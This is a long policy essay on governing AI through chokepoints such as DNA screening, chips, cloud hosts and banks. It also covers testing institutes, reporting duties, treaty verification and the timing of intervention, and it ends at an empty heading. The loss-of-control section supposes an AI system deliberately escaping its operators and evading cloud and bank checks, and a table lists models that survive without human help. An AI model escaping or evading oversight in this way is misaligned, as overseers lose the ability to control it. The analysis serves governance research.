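Only Congress can extend screening to every American buyer. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill introduced on 31 August is still in committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January, so NTI wants their sponsors to agree on a single text and pass it early in 2027. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and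 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a public letter in June calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

DNA synthesis is a chokepoint much like chipmaking, and technology is eroding it in similar ways. Private laboratories can use machines to make DNA themselves, and new methods achieve more with fewer resources. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may one day matter less than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on other places where a supplier could notice misuse, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

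### Software updates, cloud accounts and banks

Software vendors can protect people who don't know about the danger, because one fix can reach millions of machines automatically. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton describe how the industry responded to early internet worms. It tested software automatically, got better at distributing fixes and rewarded people who reported flaws. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

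The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because those tools mostly found flaws, while the newest models also build working attacks. Updates also reach only some of the systems that need them. Phones and browsers usually update themselves, but Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among poorly defended places. A hospital may also hesitate to update a machine that patients depend on. In these places, the patch gap that GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox can be much longer than a week.

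Cloud companies can control access for anyone who wants to run a large open-weight model without buying the hardware. They can identify the customer, record what the customer uses and close the account. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, but Ansari notes that controls outside the model can remain in place.

Customer checks are harder for inference than for training, because inference arrives as a large number of small requests, many from other programs, and an attacker can spread them over many accounts. The compute thresholds do not cover inference, so how carefully a host checks customers who run finished models depends largely on its own policies. A host may also lie about which model it runs, and anyone with enough hardware can avoid the checks by running a model without a host.

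Banks can stop some of the harm that cloud companies never see. The fraud campaigns that Puri simulated run on consumer hardware, but the criminal still has to receive the money. Regulated banks in most countries must identify their account holders, and they can hold a suspicious payment or freeze an account. Their coverage is probably the most complete of the four, though it fails when the victim is deceived into approving the payment, or when the money moves through a borrowed account or into cryptocurrency. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to scams that use compromised business email. That much got past the banks before today's models existed, though the figure doesn't separate out fraud that involved AI.

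Identity checks that rely on human judgement are getting weaker. In experiments Puri cites, people recognised synthetic speech only about 60% of the time, and did about as well with synthetic faces. Even a finance clerk who knows the director's voice therefore needs another way to confirm an urgent payment request, such as calling back on a known number. Banks can do nothing about disinformation or sexual deepfakes made to humiliate someone, which involve no payment.

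The law can still assign responsibility where there is no checkpoint. Gomes writes that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that deploy modified models are liable for defects. This gives businesses, though not anonymous criminals, a reason to test the models they download.

### How well defence can keep up

Users can install a software patch within days or months, but biological defences take far longer. Even the DNA policy, which requires no scientific breakthrough, will take full effect only 29 months after the president's order.

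By 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this capability had begun. If open models lag by about six months in biology, as they do on many general tests, they reached the same point by mid-2026, more than a year before the screening rules take full effect. The lag may well be longer in biology, and a model on the cusp of giving meaningful help does not necessarily enable an attack. But a government that waits for proof of the danger before it starts writing rules will probably put them into effect too late.

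Biological defences that work against many pathogens can be prepared without precise warning of an attack. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so the spending isn't wasted if no attack comes.

Loss of control over an AI system is harder to fit into the framework. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because the systems seem to do better than people. Each of those institutions can act as a checkpoint by refusing to delegate. A system that deliberately escaped its operators might need rented machines and money, so cloud companies and banks could get in its way, but they can't be relied on to stop it if it is better than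 they are at finding ways round the checks. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help here, because people have long experience of powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. There may be no substitute for control over the few leading developers in this case.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for putting resilience first. In a later essay, they call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat. Resilience spreads defences across society. They also argue that non-proliferation tends to escalate. If restrictions on the leading companies delay the spread by only a few months, a government determined to stop it would next have to restrict open weights, then access to capable closed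 models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They give the example of encryption, which the American government once treated as a weapon for export purposes. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

They say AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no physical bottleneck such as enriched uranium. This is true of copying a finished model, but training a frontier one still requires advanced chips, which are scarce. They don't oppose every restriction, however. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

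The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary. Toner takes a middle position, with a plan that includes delaying the spread by a year or two.

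If open models are only months behind closed ones, restrictions don't delay the spread of a capability for long, and defences that take years to build won't be ready in time. Whether restrictions or defences deserve priority in a given field depends on how the lag between closed and open models compares with the time needed to build defences. Researchers have measured this lag carefully for hacking but hardly at all for biology.

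The effectiveness of these defences also depends on how much a model helps with the physical work. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the fact that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model can measure how much it helps. If novices with a model still fail, the barriers beyond information are still effective. If they succeed, access to materials is the main remaining barrier, and the gaps in DNA screening become much more dangerous.

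How reliable a defence must be also depends on the harm from a single failure. A checkpoint that stopped 72% of frauds would be a great success, and banks could absorb the losses from the rest. The same rate would give little protection against a pandemic, because one successful attack may be enough to start one. A government could therefore reasonably rely on resilience against fraud while restricting models that give serious help with pathogens.

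Governments may not do the work these defences require. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is bad at all three. They think this explains the appeal of restrictions, which a president can impose alone and which fall mainly on AI companies. DNA screening will be an early test of whether governments will act, because nearly everyone in the dispute supports it. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

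## Institutions to build while the leverage lasts

DNA suppliers will submit to NIST's tests because their customers want federal grants. Governments can attach similar conditions to chips, public contracts and access to a large market. Some of what these conditions produce can last after governments lose that leverage.

Suppose an export office licenses AI chips only for data centres that report their large customers, protect model weights and admit inspectors. Ten years later, several countries sell equally good chips without conditions, so the office can no longer deny them to anyone. It still has inspectors who know what a large training run looks like from outside, and records of who built which data centres. If the legislature has written the conditions into law, the government can still demand reports from any operator on its territory. Engineers will have agreed on standard ways to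 protect weights, and companies that have reported for ten years will have the staff and software to keep reporting.

### A test for durability

Before building an institution, a government can ask whether it would still work if the upstream chokepoint were gone. The answer may depend on which chokepoint disappears. A chip register only works if there are few chip suppliers, however many AI developers there are, while testing models before release doesn't depend on who made the chips but does require that there be few developers.

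| Institution | Does it need few chip suppliers? | Does it need few developers? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | No | Only to test closed or unreleased models | British and American institutes test by agreement |
| Reporting duties | No | No, but developers must be identifiable | In force in the EU and California; New York's begin in January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No, but developers must have employees | In California's law and the EU's |
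| Chip registers | Yes | No | Partial records from export licensing |
| Data-centre registers | No | No | The EU has one for energy use |
| Treaty verification | For checks built into chips | No, but large training runs must stay in large data centres | Mostly research |

A measure that fails the test may still be worth having. Export controls fail it by definition, yet they can delay the spread of AI capabilities by years. But a government shouldn't count on such a measure for protection after the chokepoint is gone.

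### Testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release by agreement with their developers and has no legal right to see them. Ansari points out that this arrangement avoids outdated compute thresholds but depends on developers continuing to volunteer. A dozen companies that care about their reputation in London may well do so. If hundreds of companies could build such models, some would refuse, and the institute would not have enough staff to test the rest.

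An institute can test a published model without anyone's permission. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, evaluated GLM-5.2 by running its weights on rented chips. The results came too late to stop the release, but hospitals and software companies could still use them to learn what attackers were now able to do. Institutes can therefore still test models after the chokepoint is lost, but they lose early access.

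Both institutes have outlasted the politicians who created them. The Commerce Department set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The Trump administration kept it but changed its name and priorities in 2025. Britain's AISI has survived a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's latest budget put £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

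Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But AISI says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Reports from companies, victims and insiders

The EU requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California also requires its largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, so officials can learn about models that developers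 never plan to sell.

These duties don't depend on who makes the chips, and a regulator can read reports from fifty companies almost as easily as from five. But regulators can enforce the duties only against companies they can find and penalize, and someone who strips the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at home won't report it.

Reports from victims of attacks can fill part of this gap. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass, would require providers of essential services such as health care, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital can report an attack without knowing which model the attacker used, so this duty passes the durability test more fully than any duty on developers.

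Insiders may be the only people who can contradict a developer's account of a training run. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting them. Its main protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a risk may have to rely on weaker general laws. In the EU, the AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act.

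Whistleblower protection works with any number of developers, as long as building a model still takes many people. If AI systems take over most of the research, a company will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to notice and report wrongdoing.

### Registers of chips and data centres

A chip register is easy to start while a few factories make nearly all the chips, but it goes out of date quickly once officials can no longer track new chips. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity. At that rate, a register that was complete when officials lost track of production would cover 38% of capacity after one year and 15% after two.

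A data-centre register should last longer because it depends on buildings and grid connections, which are hard to hide no matter who made the chips. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s, to report their energy performance each year. The reports include electricity, water and data traffic, but not chip types or customers. Legislators could add a few questions to a form like this more easily than create a new register, and the form would continue even if interest in AI faded because energy officials need it too.

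### Checking a treaty

Rival governments that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification. One is built into the chips, others use separate equipment installed around them, and the rest rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If one layer fails, another may still catch a violation.

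One of the methods that Baker and colleagues analyse is to repeat part of a data centre's work. The operator keeps a record of what its chips did, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen pieces on a machine they trust. If the operator has falsified a share h of the pieces and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 checks will catch the operator about 95% of the time. Rerunning an honestly reported piece has to give the same answer, but AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The method also can't detect work on chips that the operator never declared.

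Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most useful for a treaty are also the least developed. One example is a meter inside the chip that counts operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could be adapted, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure version, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, meters would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and operations on Huawei's chips would go uncounted unless Huawei installed meters too.

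Equipment outside the chip does better on the durability test. Inspectors can attach a network tap, which copies the traffic between machines, or a power sensor to any maker's hardware, including chips already in use. Ansari also argues that governments are aiming too high if they demand tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has broken them, and the same standard could work for chips.

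Governments can fund this research before they agree on how dangerous AI is. *The Closing Window* argues that steering AI development, slowing it and halting it all require much the same infrastructure, because in each case officials must be able to see what large groups of chips are doing. The infrastructure is less relevant to a government that plans to rely on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports. If rivals didn't trust any of the monitoring, they could as a last resort switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose all the income from the chips.

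### Two American measures that didn't last

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report their largest training runs under a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so the requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order still set a useful precedent by showing that the government can administer reporting based on computing power, though nobody tested whether the reported figures were accurate.

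The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, was a far more ambitious attempt to turn control over chips into lasting oversight. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy as many advanced chips as they liked, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country had an allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027.

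Companies could exceed those limits by accepting conditions. A cloud company from the top tier could get a general authorisation to build abroad if it met 19 requirements, including reporting chip installations, vetting staff and protecting model weights. It also had to notify the authorities when it trained an advanced model. A company from the middle tier could eventually install about 320,000 H100-equivalents if it met strict security standards and passed a review by four American departments, which would look closely at its efforts to cut supply ties with China.

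In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The rule therefore left almost no records, inspections or trained staff. It had already antagonised many middle-tier countries. CSIS pointed out that the tier grouped Poland and the Baltic states, firm supporters of American security policy, with Yemen. Cloud companies disliked the rule too. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have broken the limit on the share of its computing power an American company could place in any one middle-tier country.

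Both measures rested on a president's authority, so the next president could drop them without Congress. They also had too few defenders. A condition on chip sales imposes burdens immediately, but its benefits appear only after companies have complied for a while. A government that wants such a measure to survive an election should start with the parts that quickly become useful, such as incident warnings that banks and hospitals come to depend on.

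### Orders, statutes, treaties and standards

| Instrument | Who can end it | Usual time to create | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | The next president or minister | Weeks or months | Executive Order 14110 |
| Statute | The legislature or a court | A year or more | SB 53, the EU AI Act |
| Treaty | Each member, for itself | Years | None yet limits frontier training |
| Private standard | The companies that follow it | Months or years | Developers' own safety frameworks |

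Statutes usually last longest in practice, though they can be changed. The EU postponed some of the AI Act's rules before they applied. In the United States, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A judge could strike down California's law and Congress could override it, but the president can't repeal it by executive order.

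Treaties are harder to make and easier to leave than they may seem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. Such treaties last mainly because members value what they get from them, and because other countries would suspect that a member who left might be planning to do what the treaty forbids.

Private standards can survive any change of government, since no official has to renew them. But the companies choose what goes into them and can relax them under competitive pressure. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), the agreement that several technology executives signed with President Trump in September focused mainly on self-regulation. Standards become more durable when others rely on them, for example when an insurer refuses to cover a data centre that doesn't follow a security standard,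 or when a statute requires companies to meet it.

### The declarations of November 2026

France presented the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

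The declaration's firmest promise is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This applies only to operations "within their control", so it doesn't cover copies that someone has downloaded. Developers also commit to disclosing what their models can do and the risks they know of. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only acknowledge the risk of safeguards being removed from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it.

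In the Paris Call, governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. They also agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

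The Paris declaration builds on a September appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in the appeal, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission sought mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The declaration is weaker on both points, perhaps because companies had to sign it too.

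Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November and wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. G20 agreements are political promises, so even a completed compact would need national laws to enforce it.

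Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a better forum than Paris for engaging them, but either can block or weaken an agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. That order puts lasting oversight at risk because an international deal may never come, whereas Parliament could, without anyone else's consent, give AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain.

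UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight. The UN's report, carried by allAfrica (2026), quotes a more modest request that they "begin discussions" on one. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His call is not binding, and his successor will have to pursue it because he leaves office at the end of December.

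### Why a country without chips would join

Most countries make no advanced chips and have no frontier developer, so they can't offer to limit their own AI development in exchange for limits by others. They can also already download capable open models without accepting anyone's conditions.

The Diffusion Rule shows how a supplier can drive such countries away. CSIS expected some in the middle tier to resent being kept a generation behind and to work together on a "Third Way", AI technology good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. The rule also encouraged them to use open models, since it controlled exports of closed models' weights but not of published weights. China's open-weight developers would have been the obvious beneficiaries.

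Some of these countries matter a great deal to any chip-tracking system. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. *The Closing Window* suggests that other governments could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, unless those states held enough untracked chips for a dangerous training run.

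Computing power is one thing richer countries can offer. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give poorer countries a basic amount of it through shared regional pools of chips. Such a pool could also make oversight easier, because a few known sites with a common operator are simpler to register than the same chips scattered among many owners. Members could also make registration a condition of use.

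Countries may also want help with testing. A UN scientific panel found that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. The large institutes are unlikely to test models thoroughly in these languages. Some countries want a say in rules that will affect them anyway. According to allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI.

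When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She said the switch must be a condition of sale. President Macron similarly proposed making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles. The EU could enforce such a condition because companies can't easily give up its customers. But a company could leave Barbados, so small countries would have to set their terms together. A kill switch also wouldn't stop people from using downloaded models.

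### Capture, outdated categories and misuse

An early institution can come to serve the companies it oversees. A testing institute that relies on developers to grant access voluntarily has a reason not to publish embarrassing results, and its staff may hope to work for those developers later. METR's study of Anthropic, which the company redacted, shows how much control over its published findings an evaluator without legal powers can lose. Legislators can reduce the risk with a legal right of access, public funding, a delay before staff may join a company they have tested, and several evaluators who check one another's work. Institutions would still depend on developers for expertise, especially while developers pay far better than governments.

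Institutions can also write the wrong categories into law. The Diffusion Rule set its allocations in units of computing power until the end of 2027, although chips were improving quickly. CSIS calculated that an allocation of about 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. A country whose limit seemed generous for one generation of chips could therefore be well behind by the next.

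A better-designed law states its purpose and duties in the main text and puts the numbers in a technical annex that officials can update. The EU's AI Act partly works this way, since the Commission can amend both the threshold and the annex of criteria for designating risky models. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's main definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, though only the legislature can make them.

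Review dates are risky because they give opponents a regular chance to weaken the law. A sunset clause, which ends a law unless legislators renew it, is especially dangerous for an institution whose benefits are hard to see. Legislators can instead keep the law in force unless they vote to change it, and require officials to explain publicly why they have left an outdated number unchanged.

The most serious objection is that governments may use these institutions for other purposes. A register of chips and customers could help a government find dissidents or favour its own companies, and an international inspector could be a spy. Legislators can limit what officials collect, how long they keep it and which agencies may see it, and let people sue if officials break the limits. Inspections between rivals would require equipment that shows whether a data centre is following the rules without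 revealing its code or weights. Baker and colleagues treat the storage of such sensitive data as a separate technical problem.

Governments can also use testing against their rivals. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI in 2025, it told the institute to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and to guard against foreign regulation of American companies. CAISI's findings about Chinese models may be sound, but Beijing has little reason to trust them. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods. If those methods are published, Chinese and American researchers could repeat each other's tests.

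## When to act, and what early or late action costs

Inspectors, registers and treaties take years to put in place, so a government that wants them in time has to start before it is sure it needs them. *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the fullest case for starting now. Barnett argues that if governments later come to believe the risks of AI development are unacceptable, they may no longer be able to restrain it, even if everyone by then agrees that restraint is necessary.

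### What could close the window

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, drafts a treaty for the regime Barnett wants to keep possible. States would ban training runs above a set number of operations, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let someone build a dangerous model below the training limit. Rival states would check one another's compliance. People could keep using today's models, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous.

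The plan relies on stopping a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because running one takes so few chips. A developer also can't prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training spreads the weights across many chips and saves many versions. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor, so governments might have to act well before any model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

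Barnett describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners learn to deceive the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Developers train dangerous models across scattered sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or heavier use of inference replace large training runs |
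| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, publishes one, or releases one that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

Governments can recover from most of the political failures. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But governments can't recall a published model or make researchers forget a better algorithm.

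Barnett also warns that governments may not notice a point of no return until they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict before training what a model will be able to do, or how to tell whether a system could drive AI research by itself. Barnett therefore recommends acting early rather than waiting for a clear signal.

MIRI itself favours going further. Its *Summary* (2026) of its research on AI governance concludes that the only way to avoid an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. But people who don't want a halt can still support keeping the option. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments or cause a backlash, but still argues that governments should be able to restrain AI.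 In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the research organisation LawAI, Winter and Bullock (2026) oppose a treaty against frontier development but want governments to spend heavily on preparing to regulate.

Barnett says the recommended preparations would cost relatively little today. That is plausible for reporting duties and research into monitoring, but less so for limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and making new chips stop working unless their location is verified. Universities and small cloud companies would bear the costs of those two proposals immediately, even if the off switch were never needed.

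### How long each chokepoint might last

*The Closing Window* gives no dates. The dates in the table below are estimates based on projecting current trends forward from December 2026. M marks an entry based mainly on measurement, including estimates from incomplete data, and J marks one based mainly on judgement. The last column uses Barnett's ratings where they apply.

| Chokepoint, and what would count as losing it | Distance now | Rate of change | Dates and assumption | Can governments regain it? |
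|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a training run: 500 H100s can match, in 100 days, what takes 10²⁶ operations today (J) | 50-fold (J) | Methods improve 3- to 60-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold (M) | Late 2027 to autumn 2029, if these rates continue (J) | Almost impossible |
| Controlling training through compute at all: one H100 can do the same in a year (J) | About 3,000-fold (M) | Methods improve 3- to 60-fold a year (M) | Late 2028 to early 2034, if these rates continue (J) | Almost impossible |
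| Access to closed models: an open-weight model matches today's best public ones (J) | 2 to 8 months (M) | No clear overall trend (M) | February to August 2027, if the lag stays the same (J) | Almost impossible |
| Chipmaking equipment: China mass-produces advanced AI chips without foreign machines (J) | Huawei makes about 1/26 of Nvidia's computing power (M) | Huawei stays about four years behind until 2030 (J) | Early 2030s to after 2036, depending on China's EUV machines (J) | Difficult |
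| Tracking sold chips: 10,000 H100s are missing, enough for 10²⁶ operations in four months (J) | Already passed: 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (M) | Still rising (M) | Already lost by this strict standard (J) | Difficult |
| Rented chips: Chinese companies can rent them at scale without a licence (J) | An American rule has limited this since November 2026 | Depends on policy | Whenever officials repeal the rule or stop enforcing it (J) | Reversible (J) |
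| Large training sites: runs over the internet match frontier runs (J) | About 1,000-fold (M) | Internet runs grow 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold (M) | About 2031 if both trends continue, but probably later (J) | Difficult |
| Few frontier developers: dozens come within months of the leader (J) | Five led in compute in late 2025 (M) | Two leaders' spending grows three- to fourfold a year, faster than the supply of chips (M) | No date on current trends; sooner if progress stalls (J) | Difficult (J) |

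The earliest dates are for capabilities that already exist. Each new dangerous capability gives governments another period to act, because the leading developers' newest training runs will still be easy to find. For automated hacking at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that period ended in August 2026.

The table partly supports Barnett's argument, because the chokepoints likely to be lost within three years include those that governments can't regain. It also suggests that different measures have different deadlines. Controls on chipmaking equipment may last into the 2030s, and the US government regained some control over rented chips in November 2026.

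The table has no row for training a model that can automate AI research, because nobody can measure how close developers are to doing so, and the findings of METR and Epoch AI support different conclusions.

### Acting before the effects are clear

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol and smog. When people later understood the damage, they had already built their towns and industries around cars.

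*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) concludes from this pattern that the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. An early rule based on little evidence might prevent a harm that a later, well-informed rule can't.

Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money. To decide how much to spend on it, a government has to predict how likely and how serious its mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought impossible for a new technology. Croy replies that with most technologies, people are neither completely ignorant nor informed only when it is too late to act. AI fits this description quite well, since researchers can already measure how fast some of its capabilities spread.

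Collingridge's advice also conflicts with governing AI through chokepoints. Genus and Stirling explain that a system of many small units leaves more options open than a system of a few large ones, because people can change one unit without rebuilding the rest. Barnett wants AI chips and their production to stay concentrated so that governments can control them, which preserves their options but leaves everyone else with fewer.

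### What an option is worth

An example shows when preparing early is worthwhile. Suppose a chip register costs 1 unit to build now, and in two years the government will learn whether a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is, temporarily banning its training will cost 20 units and prevent harm worth 100, but officials can enforce the ban only with a register. If the government waits until then to build one, chips may have spread too widely for it to do so.

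Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and q the probability that waiting makes the register impossible. The expected costs are

register now: 1 + 20p

wait: p × [100q + 21(1 − q)]

A government that waits and then discovers a danger either suffers the full harm or pays 21 for the register and the ban together.

| Danger is real (p) | Waiting makes a register impossible (q) | Cost of register now | Cost of waiting |
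|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the first case, the register is worth building even though the government will probably never use it. Waiting is better in the second case because the government can almost certainly build the register later, and in the third because the danger is so unlikely. An immediate ban would cost 21, including the register, and would be the worst choice in all three cases.

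The example assumes that the warning comes in time, which Barnett doubts. Suppose there is an even chance that it comes too late for a ban to help, and a 40% chance that the danger is real. Building only the register now then has an expected cost of

1 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 25

and the immediate ban becomes the better choice. Two people could accept the same costs and still disagree about a halt because one thinks danger more likely, or warning less likely, than the other does.

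Economists have studied similar choices about when to act on pollution. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that irreversible environmental damage favours acting early, while irreversible spending, such as fitting filters to power stations, favours waiting.

In Pindyck's example, a pollution policy that costs $2 billion prevents expected damage of $2.5 billion, so adopting it now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the damage may turn out to be mild, and a government that waits ten years to find out does better by $87 million. If the pollution takes twice as long to clear, acting now is better by $162 million.

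Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck makes the possible damage more variable but keeps the average the same, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million, because the government loses more if it pays for a policy it turns out not to need. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a stronger argument for preparations that are cheap or easy to abandon than for costly, irreversible measures.

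### The case for waiting

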